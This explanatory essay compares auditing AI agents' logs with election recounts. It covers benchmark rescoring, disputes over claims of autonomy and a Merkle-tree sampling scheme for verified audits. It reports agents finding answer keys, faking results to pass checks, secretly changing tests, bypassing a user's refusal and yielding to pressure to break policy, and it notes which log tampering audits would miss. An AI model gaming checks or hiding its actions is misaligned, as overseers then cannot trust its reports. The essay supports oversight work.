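Checking a company's claim against an AI log may be much harder than recounting an election, even if the log is complete and genuine and the auditor has permission to read it. In a recount, everyone agrees that the question is what each voter chose, and officials follow legal rules for reading doubtful marks. They know how many ballots there should be and can compare the new total with the published one. The losing side has a strong motive to find mistakes. Under these conditions, two groups in Humboldt County using different machines and software got results within about 0.05% of each other after correcting their errors.

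How many of these conditions an AI log meets depends on the claim.

| What a recount needs | Ballots | Transcripts of a published test | Log of an agent in everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed question | What did the voter choose? | Did the model complete the task? | Did the agent cheat or cause harm? |
| A rule for doubtful cases | State law | The test's answer key and scoring rules | Whatever definition the reviewer adopts |
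| A known number of records | Ballots issued and voters checked in | Tasks multiplied by attempts | Known only to the company, if at all |
| A total to compare with | The official result | The published score | Often none |
| Rivals looking for errors | Candidates and parties | Competing developers and researchers | Customers and litigants, if they can get the log |

### Rescoring published tests

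The closest match to a ballot recount is rescoring the transcripts of a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) made this possible for nine benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. The researchers ran agents based on nine models through tests of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They published all the logs from the 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000.

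The researchers then used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the tests for shortcuts, broken tools and other problems. In eight cases on a test of web research, an agent had found the answer key online. In other cases, agents doing scientific programming had typed in a plausible result to get past the automatic checks. The researchers read a sample of the flagged transcripts. This check shows how often the flags were right, but not how many problems the language model missed.

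The most serious problem Kapoor and colleagues found was in TAU-bench Airline, a customer service test. The instructions for an agent that came with the test included some of the test's tasks as worked examples. They discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they threw out that agent's results.

Some of the same researchers later examined TAU-bench Airline task by task in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, a simulated customer asks for something such as a refund, and the agent has to look up the booking and follow the airline's written policy. The researchers tested 13 models and measured the share of tasks that each would complete five times out of five. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones on which the better agents did relatively badly.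 Two language models judged whether the failures were the agents' fault, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

They concluded that half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring, such as a seat-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

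The faulty tasks were exactly half of the test, so by these figures agents scored only about 1.6% on them, as one would expect if the tasks were nearly impossible. But the researchers had searched for faults among tasks that agents failed, and had told the language models to stop if an agent had passed. The search could therefore find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes, like a recount that reexamines only the ballots counted against one candidate. The true average may be somewhat below 40%. The individual faults are still convincing, because the researchers listed them by task and released the transcripts for anyone to check.

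Other corrections have raised some scores and lowered others. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one test by 16%, and overly strict limits on numerical answers that understated Claude Opus 4.5's on another by 17%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared scores with and without a loophole in five cases, and found that the loophole had added between 0.447 and 1.00 to the score. In the most extreme case, the agent had submitted nothing. An audit had already confirmed the loopholes in all five cases, so they show how much a loophole can inflate a score but not how common loopholes are.

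Election recounts almost never change a total by anything like this much. Officials have had many elections to find the faults in their ballots and rules, while companies may start advertising their scores on a benchmark when it is only a year or two old.

### How often graders agree

After finishing their review, Kirgis and colleagues learned that a team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks. The two teams agreed on 41 of them (82%). Of the other nine, Amazon's team alone flagged four as faulty, and Kirgis and colleagues alone flagged five. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because Kirgis and colleagues had flagged exactly half of the tasks, so the teams would have agreed on about 25 by chance. By contrast, Georgia's reviewers changed their reading of the voter's intent on only 11 of 16,909 hand-marked ballots.

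The language models were a little less reliable. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on 36 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40. Of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, GPT-5 caught 23 and Claude caught 24, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 others and Claude flagged nine. The researchers had the models' first results before they made their own checks, which may have inflated the agreement. Newer models would probably do better.

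False flags distort the result most when the behavior is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 10,000 tasks. An AI grader catches 95 of these but also wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 honest tasks. It would report a cheating rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. An auditor can correct for this by having people read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged transcripts.

Some tests already use AI graders to look for cheating. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) mentions one that raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents, and another that searches agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and marks suspicious runs for review.

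One objection to this approach is that somebody then has to check the AI grader, and perhaps the checker after that. Kirgis and colleagues reply that noticing a particular behavior in a transcript is much easier than doing a long task, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a useful grader. Their figures partly support this. The models missed very little, so they could save people a lot of reading, but a company or auditor that published the models' flags as a final count would have overstated the number of faulty tasks by at least 30%.

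### Counting how often an agent cheats

Two reviewers can also read every log correctly and still disagree. Suppose a company says its programming agent cheats in fewer than 3% of tasks, and two reviewers read the same 1,000 task logs. The first counts a task as cheating if the agent's result came from a shortcut instead of the work the user asked for. The second counts it if the agent tried to deceive the user, even if the attempt failed.

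| What the agent did | Tasks | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the software tests so that its code would pass, and hid this | 8 | Cheating | Cheating |
| Changed the tests and told the user | 12 | Cheating | Not cheating |
| Copied a published solution and told the user | 25 | Cheating | Not cheating |
| Secretly tried to change the tests, but security settings stopped it | 15 | Not cheating | Cheating |
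| None of these | 940 | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| **Reported rate** | **1,000** | **4.5%** | **2.3%** |

The first reviewer would call the company's claim false, and the second would call it true. They agree on only eight cases of cheating. They might also disagree about what to divide by. If the agent had a chance to change the tests in only 200 tasks, the second reviewer could reasonably report 23 out of 200, or 11.5%.

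Kirgis and colleagues had to make choices like these when they measured how easily customers could talk an agent into breaking the airline's policy. They used 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. They counted an agent as giving way only if, after the customer pressed it, it broke a clear rule and did what the customer wanted. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give way as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores on the test itself. Refunding the wrong booking by mistake would not count, so an airline worried about every improper refund would need to count the same transcripts differently.

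The choice of question can matter even when a test is scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study of SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the fixes that passed. It is reasonable to ask either whether a fix passes the tests or whether a maintainer would accept it, and a company can truthfully advertise its result on the easier question.

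Georgia's rule that a mark must fill 10% of the oval is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because the state chose it before anyone knew whom it would help. An AI company could likewise publish its definition of cheating, with examples of doubtful cases, before it collects the logs. Reviewers could then use that definition to check the company's figure for cheating, and argue separately about whether the definition was good.

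However, a definition can't supply facts missing from the log. The log might show that an agent deleted a folder but not whether the user still needed it. To measure harm, an auditor would often have to ask the people affected.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A scientific dispute in the fall of 2026 was about what AI agents had done by themselves, which their logs would seem to show. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists." The system, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene and a long series of DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the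 new system does.

Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single research brief, to look for new systems of this kind in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye."

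Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist, said that his team had found the enzyme system first. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre had worked on the system for four years without publishing the results. He wanted to know whether Claude had reached its conclusion by its own reasoning or whether his team's work had helped steer it, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's account of his interview with The New York Times.

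Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre later told CNN "it is essentially the same finding." He had kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and acknowledged that he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search much more than the company implied. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin also emphasized the role of experts, noting that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data.

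According to Anadolu Ajansı, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team could not see such records. Since 2025, however, the company has asked consumers for permission to train on their conversations, so its statement about training may have referred only to the model in question, or to accounts like Mestre's.

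An auditor could use the agents' logs to determine whether anyone stepped in during the 21.5 hours. A person would need about five years of full-time work to read the 215.6 million tokens the search used, but a program could quickly list every message that came from a human. The logs would also contain the exact wording of the brief, which matters because "Find new enzyme systems" is a high-level direction, whereas "look for repeats beside this family of enzymes" would have given away much of the answer. The auditor could also see which scientific papers the agents had read.

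But the logs of this one search would not show whether Anthropic had tried other briefs first. If its scientists had run ten searches, improving the brief each time, the tenth would look just as autonomous in its log as if it had been the only one.

An auditor would need the training records to determine whether Mestre's conversations had influenced the model. The auditor could check his account settings and search the training data for distinctive phrases or DNA sequences from his drafts. A match would be strong evidence of influence, while finding none would be weaker evidence against it, since a conversation might have entered the data as a summary or paraphrase. The auditor could also use separate records of who had opened his conversations to test the statement that the biology team had no access to them.

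Training records could also reveal less obvious human guidance. Anthropic said that one team worked on everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory experiments. If the team's biologists had taught the model what to look for around such enzymes, they could have influenced the search even if they gave it no instructions during the search.

No log could show whether Claude would have found the system without a particular piece of training. Anthropic could in principle train another model without it and repeat the search, but this would be very expensive, and one failed search might only mean that the agents were less lucky. A log also couldn't settle how much human help the word "autonomous" allows. Biologists will have to decide whether the two findings are the same, once they can compare the preprint with Mestre's drafts.

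If Mestre's conversations with Claude contain the finding and have reliable dates, the records on Anthropic's own servers may help him show that he had it before the company's agents did. A time-stamped hash of his draft would also have established the date.

### Who would do the recounting?

In an election, each side looks for the mistakes that hurt it, so together they have reason to look for every kind of mistake. An AI company has a similar incentive, and plenty of staff, to find scoring errors that lower its results, but someone else needs to look for errors that raise them.

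Competing developers have the skill and the motive to check a company's training records, but the company is less likely to show the records to them than to anyone else. Competitors may also prefer not to draw attention to a weakness that their own models share. Rivalry works better as a check when the material is public. Amazon, which develops its own models, could check TAU-bench because Sierra, the company that made it, had published it.

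Businesses that use agents know which failures would cost them the most, so Kirgis and colleagues want them to help decide what reviewers should look for. An airline, for example, would care more about improper refunds than about an agent's general score. But it would normally see only its own logs, so it could not tell whether other airlines had the same problem.

In the lawsuit over ChatGPT's logs, experts for OpenAI and for the publishers searched the same 20 million conversations, which is probably the closest thing so far to rival parties at a recount. Each side had a strong reason to attack the other's figures. But both were looking for copied articles, and neither had a reason to report other problems, such as dangerous medical advice.

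Academic researchers can ask broader questions, and they gain a reputation by finding errors. They still need money and access. Kapoor and colleagues had grants from philanthropic foundations and Princeton University, and OpenAI let them use its models for free. Kirgis's coauthors include people from Transluce and Meridian Labs, which make software for reading agents' logs, so some of them have a stake in the idea that such reading is necessary. That matters little for the 25 faulty tasks, because others can check them. In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the reviewers saw only what the company selected. Reviewers with such limited access can't do a recount, however independent they are.

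Kirgis and colleagues want companies to release the logs behind the test scores they announce, with restricted access where necessary. They write that companies currently ask the public to trust those scores without evidence.

### When someone misreads the data

Giving more people access to the logs would also produce more false alarms. After the 2020 election, Arizona's Republican-led Senate hired the company Cyber Ninjas to review Maricopa County's ballots and records. Its chief executive, Doug Logan, had promoted claims of election fraud. In July 2021, Logan told senators there was no clear record that the county had sent out 74,243 of the mail ballots it had received, and Donald Trump soon repeated the claim.

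Logan had compared two lists that the county prepares for political parties, one of early ballots requested and one of early ballots returned. The second list also included people who had voted early in person, and the county had no reason to mail them a ballot. People who knew the lists soon pointed this out, but the claim had already spread widely.

Cyber Ninjas also counted the county's 2.1 million paper ballots by hand and found that Joe Biden's lead was 360 votes larger than in the official result. Unlike the search through the lists, the hand count had a fixed question and an official total that anyone could compare it with, though the company's motives were the same in both.

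AI logs would be easy to misread in the same way. In many safety tests, an agent works in a simulated company with invented employees and fake passwords. Someone reading the transcript could easily mistake a simulated break-in for a real one. They might also count one incident several times because the agent retried the same command, or report an alarming line from a story that a user asked the model to write.

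Company officials could cite such mistakes as a reason to keep the logs closed. But access also lets people correct errors. In the Maricopa case, Logan's critics could explain the mistake because they understood the same lists. This argument is much weaker if only one auditor has the log. Nobody else outside the company could then check an alarming report, and if the company denied it, many people would assume a cover-up.

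## How could auditors be given verified copies of AI logs?

Most of the tools an auditor would need already exist, but nobody seems to have combined them for an AI company's logs. The following scheme illustrates how they might be combined.

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages people's email and files. In a 30-day month the agent takes 10 million actions, each with its own log entry, and the company says that fewer than 1% of them went against the user's instructions. An outside auditor could check this in eight steps:

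1. Before the month begins, the company and the auditor agree in writing which events the company must log. The list covers every message the agent sends, every file it changes or deletes, every request for permission, and every time someone switches logging off or on. They also agree on what counts as going against instructions.
2. The company's software writes an entry before each action takes effect. It hashes each field with its own random value, then combines these hashes into one for the whole entry.
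3. Every hour, the company adds the new entries to a Merkle tree and sends the root to five witnesses, at least four of which must sign it.
4. The company keeps the entries for 12 months.
5. Once the witnesses have signed the month's last root, the auditor picks 600 entries at random.
6. The company hands over those entries, with proofs that they belong to the tree. It can withhold a confidential field by sending the field's hash instead, but it has to give a reason.
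7. The auditor compares the number of entries with counts from outside the company, such as email providers' records of the messages the agent sent.
8. The auditor publishes the findings, along with the number of withheld fields and any mismatch that the company couldn't explain.

Neither the company nor the auditor should be able to influence the random draw. Election officials often choose ballots for a risk-limiting audit by rolling ten-sided dice in public and entering the digits into a program that anyone can rerun. The company and the auditor could choose logs the same way.

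The software writes each entry before it acts, so a crash might leave an entry for an action that never happened, but not an unrecorded action. Saving every entry securely before going on takes time, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this delay in software that has to record each decision it makes about an AI system.

The 12-month period comes from *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), which compares the logging rules in several laws and industry standards. That period is twice the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems.

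Witnesses see only hashes, but Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that registering even a bare hash reveals that an interaction took place at about that time. Witnesses also need to know how many entries the tree contains, so they would notice an unusually busy hour. The company could hide this by adding blank entries so that every hour has the same number of entries. An auditor who drew a blank entry would draw again.

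### What a sample of 600 can show

The proofs for 600 entries and the month's 720 hourly roots take up at most about 484 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. A tree with 23 levels has room for about 8.4 million entries, so this one needs 24. Each proof contains at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes, so 600 proofs come to about 461 kilobytes. The roots add another 23 kilobytes.

If the auditor finds no bad actions among the 600, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, which supports the company's claim. If they find 12, the best estimate is 2%, give or take about one percentage point, and the claim is probably false.

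The sample is much less useful for finding rare events.

| Bad actions among 10 million | Chance that a sample of 600 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.06% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten serious incidents, the auditor would need to read about 2.6 million randomly drawn entries. Searching the whole log for them makes more sense, and some searches are easy. For example, if the agent deleted an entire folder 2,000 times, the auditor could ask for all 2,000 entries, and the proofs would be about 1.5 megabytes.

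Other searches need a program that reads every entry, for example to find cases where a user refused permission and the agent found another way to do the task. The company might run the program on only part of the log. To detect this, the program can rebuild the tree from the entries it reads, and the auditor can compare the result with the root that the witnesses hold. At 10 kilobytes per entry, the log would be 100 gigabytes, which an ordinary server could hash in minutes. The program would have to run on a machine that the company can't tamper with, or the company could fake the output.

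The auditor can also test the search by opening a few customer accounts under other names during the month and trying to get the agent to ignore its instructions. If the search misses those incidents, it probably missed real ones too.

### Which faults would get through

The scheme would catch some of the four faults in AI logs much more reliably than others.

| Fault | What could catch it | What would still get through |
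|---|---|---|
| An event was never logged | Comparing the entries with outside counts | An internal test that no outsider knows about |
| An entry was false when written | Comparing sampled entries with someone else's records, or rerunning the model | A plausible false entry about an event that nobody else recorded |
| Someone changed an entry later | The hourly root | A change made before the next root |
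| The company shows a misleading selection | The auditor's random draw | Problems of a kind that the agreed list of events leaves out |

About 14,000 entries arrive each hour, and the company could alter any of them before sending the next root. Sending roots more often would reduce that number. Chrome requires Certificate Transparency logs of the newest design to add each certificate within one minute, and if the company sent a root every minute, it could alter only about 230 entries at a time. An employee would have less time to cover up a mistake, but software designed to write false entries could still do so.

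Counts kept by outside parties are the main defense against missing entries. Suppose the log contains 412,000 sent emails, but the email providers recorded 415,000. An auditor's sample could not include the other 3,000, because they are not in the tree. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design relies on this kind of comparison. The user, the agent and the outside service each keep records of the same task, and the service records the request it received rather than the agent's account of it. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to keep records or if everyone involved colludes.

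Internal safety tests usually involve no outside service, so nobody else has a count. As a partial remedy, an AI company could send the witnesses a hash of its plan for each test before running it. If no results followed, the auditor would ask why. Leading medical journals have similarly required researchers since 2005 to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide a trial that goes badly. But an AI company could still try out a test privately and register it only once it expected a good score.

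False entries are also hard to detect, because the percentages for the sample of 600 apply only to problems the auditor can recognize. If a log falsely recorded that a user had approved a deletion, the entry would look harmless unless the auditor asked the user.

### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency is a closer precedent for this scheme than published ballots are. An election office publishes one set of images after an election, and the public mostly has to trust that nobody changed them beforehand. Certificate authorities issue certificates continuously, much as an AI company's systems write log entries. The operator of each certificate log commits to the certificates as they arrive, and the system's designers assumed that an operator might cheat.

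Browser makers and other companies check the logs continually. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer 2025), the Chrome team expects each log to be available 99% of the time. Its monitoring software checks that certificates appear in the logs and that the trees stay consistent, and its engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

Others keep complete copies. In *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, a mailing-list post about one certificate led the company SSLMate to suspect a much wider fault that was producing certificates that don't work on Apple devices. SSLMate could investigate at once because it has a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents. If an auditor noticed one odd entry in an AI company's private log, no outsider would have a copy to search for others like it.

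The lack of outside copies would also matter when a log closed. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, would shut down its older logs by the end of February 2026 and use a newer design. People who had copied the old logs could still check their copies. If an AI company went bankrupt and lost its records, the witnesses would still have the hashes, but nobody could produce the files to check against them.

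Google's rules for Chrome required certificate authorities to start logging all website certificates by June 15, 2026. DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, said it would log even its test certificates from June 1. A similar rule for AI companies would require them to log internal experiments as well as customers' use.

The biggest difference is that certificates are public, so website owners can check for false ones issued for their sites. AI logs can't be open to everyone, but a company could send each customer the proofs for that customer's own entries, so that customers could check whether any are missing.

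### Other systems that prove things about secret records

Apple also maintains a public append-only log, but it records software instead of events. An iPhone can send requests that need a larger AI model to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log, and that outside researchers would be able to inspect that software (quoted in Willison, 2024).

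This gives users good evidence of which program handled a request, but an auditor would learn little about what the program then did. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out rules that keep even the company's staff from bypassing the privacy protections and forbid server logs that would undermine them. An auditor could not use such a system to find out how often a model gave dangerous advice. Some critics also doubt the evidence about the software. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, Apple has extended the system to Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and outsiders still can't rebuild the programs from the published source code to confirm that they match.

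In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) look at decisions whose rules have to stay secret, such as the choice of which tax returns to audit. The tax agency would commit to its rule before seeing any returns. Later it would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that it had applied the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. The proofs would not show that the rule is good, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some purposes. They would probably be inefficient for a large language model, because its "rule" includes billions of numbers.

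Their more general advice is easier to follow. They argue that engineers can do far more for accountability while designing a system than by adding tools afterward. For example, before the company writes the first log entry in the illustrative scheme, it has to choose which fields to hash separately.

Government surveillance is a closer match than certificates for the secrecy of AI logs, because courts seal many surveillance orders so that the targets don't find out. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions, prove that they followed the rules without revealing the details, and jointly compute totals for the public. Since a court, a police force and a phone company may all have records of the same order, each could also help reveal another's omissions. An AI company's internal test lacks this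 check because only the company keeps records of it.

*Attestable Audits* describes a way to check whether customers are using the same model that the company tested, which a log audit can easily miss. Protected hardware runs the test and publishes a record linking the score to hashes of the model and the test questions. Someone who later uses the model on similar hardware can get proof that it is the one with that score. Running a small model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the prototype, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. The auditor receives only an overall score, so this method would complement an audit of transcripts but could not replace one.

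### Standards for agents' logs

Common standards would let an auditor use the same software at several companies. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a generalized version of Certificate Transparency. The standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), describes services that add signed statements to an append-only log and return receipts. It was written with software suppliers in mind, but much of it would suit AI logs. A company can submit a hash in place of a sensitive document and register the same statement with several services.

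Proposals for AI agents build on this work. The format by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele has fields for the user's messages, the model's replies, the tools it used and, where available, its reasoning. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) offers another format. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that someone other than the operator hold the evidence, because operators can change logs they control.

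These drafts are by individuals and have no formal standing. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for an IETF session that could have led to a working group on auditing agents. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

Researchers have been building systems in the meantime. In February, *Right to History* (2026) stated that nobody had yet applied Certificate Transparency's design to an agent's actions at the operating-system level, and set out to do so. In September, *NovaFabric* (2026) presented a way to seal the record of a whole agent session with a signature, an independent timestamp and a Merkle tree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) would use a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, where the illustrative scheme uses witnesses.

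Two other standards could help decide which events to log. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that an international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and that a related European standard was open for comment. The international standard describes a common set of logging capabilities, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the European draft has companies identify the relevant events as part of managing their risks. This makes sense because products in the field differ so much, but a company that underestimated its risks would list too few events. The illustrative scheme therefore gives the auditor a say in the list.

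### Would companies keep fewer logs?

A company that expects an auditor to read its logs may record less. OpenAI had to hand over millions of conversations in the New York Times lawsuit, which gives other companies a reason to delete theirs sooner.

Engineers need many of the same logs to find faults, which limits how much a company can cut back its logging. The agreed list of events also sets a minimum, and the auditor can report a failure if a kind of entry is missing. But a list can't easily force employees to write down their doubts about a test. Staff who expect outsiders to read their notes may discuss problems in person instead.

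Milder penalties for honest disclosure might help. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in aviation since 1976, and US regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that people report this way. A regulator could similarly treat a fault that appears in a company's log more leniently than one the company failed to record. This leniency would have to exclude serious or deliberate harm, or companies could escape punishment by documenting their misconduct.

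### Who would pay?

Storing the 100 gigabytes in this example would cost a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged 100 kilobytes each, they would fill about 48 terabytes, slightly less than SSLMate's database of certificates. Saved copies of models and full sets of training data are far larger, so the scheme is better suited to records of tests and agents' actions.

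Staff time would cost more. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every sampled entry, 600 entries would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. Lawyers and engineers would also have to prepare redactions and answer questions. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a startup might not be able to, so lawmakers could exempt small developers, as Illinois does with its audit requirement.

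### Deleting records without breaking the tree

People in the EU can ask a company to delete their personal data, but an append-only log is supposed to be permanent. The scheme can accommodate both if the company responds to a deletion request by erasing the text and the random values but keeping the hashes. Auditors can still verify the rest of the tree, and nobody can test guesses about the deleted text without the random values. A data protection authority might still object to keeping the hashes, so a company would need to settle this before using the scheme.

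A dishonest company could also erase embarrassing entries and blame its users for the deletions. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system with "accountable deletion," which an AI company could adopt by logging the date and reason for each deletion. Any entry that disappeared after the auditor's draw would then look suspicious.

The auditor can also report how much the deletions could affect the result. Suppose 30 of the 600 sampled entries were deleted, and 12 of the other 570 show the agent going against instructions. If all the deleted entries were harmless, the rate in the sample is 2%. If all of them were bad, it is 7%. Both figures are above the company's 1%, so the sample doesn't support its claim, whatever the deleted entries contained.

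If a company normally erases conversations within 30 days, the auditor could draw a sample every week. The company would then need to keep only the sampled conversations for longer, which is much better for privacy than storing everyone's for a year.

### A valid proof for a misleading log

Some people will take a matching hash to mean the log is true. Web browsers had a similar problem with the padlock they showed beside a site's address when the connection was encrypted. Many people thought it meant the site was trustworthy, although fraudulent sites could have padlocks too. Google replaced the icon in Chrome in 2023.

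Birkholz and colleagues warn in the IETF standard that an organization can register a false statement, and that registering it proves only who made it. An auditor's report should state its limits just as plainly. It might begin, "These 600 entries have not changed since the company committed to them. We could not confirm that it logged every action." The auditor's contract should forbid the company from quoting only the first sentence in its advertising.

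There is a good case for using the scheme despite this risk, because without commitments an auditor can't rule out later changes either and has less evidence.

### Why would a company take part?

Companies have no general duty to join a scheme like this, and the IETF standard cannot make them. Birkholz and colleagues note that an organization may register only some of its statements, or none. They advise people to accept only statements that have a receipt from a service they trust. The same approach works for certificates because browsers enforce it.

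AI has no equivalent of the browser yet. Regulators could fill that role, and from 2028 Illinois's auditors may be able to argue that they need commitments to do their work. Large customers could also refuse to buy an agent without commitments. A hospital, for example, could insist on verified copies of every entry about its own patients, but it would have much less influence over the tests that the company runs before selling the agent.
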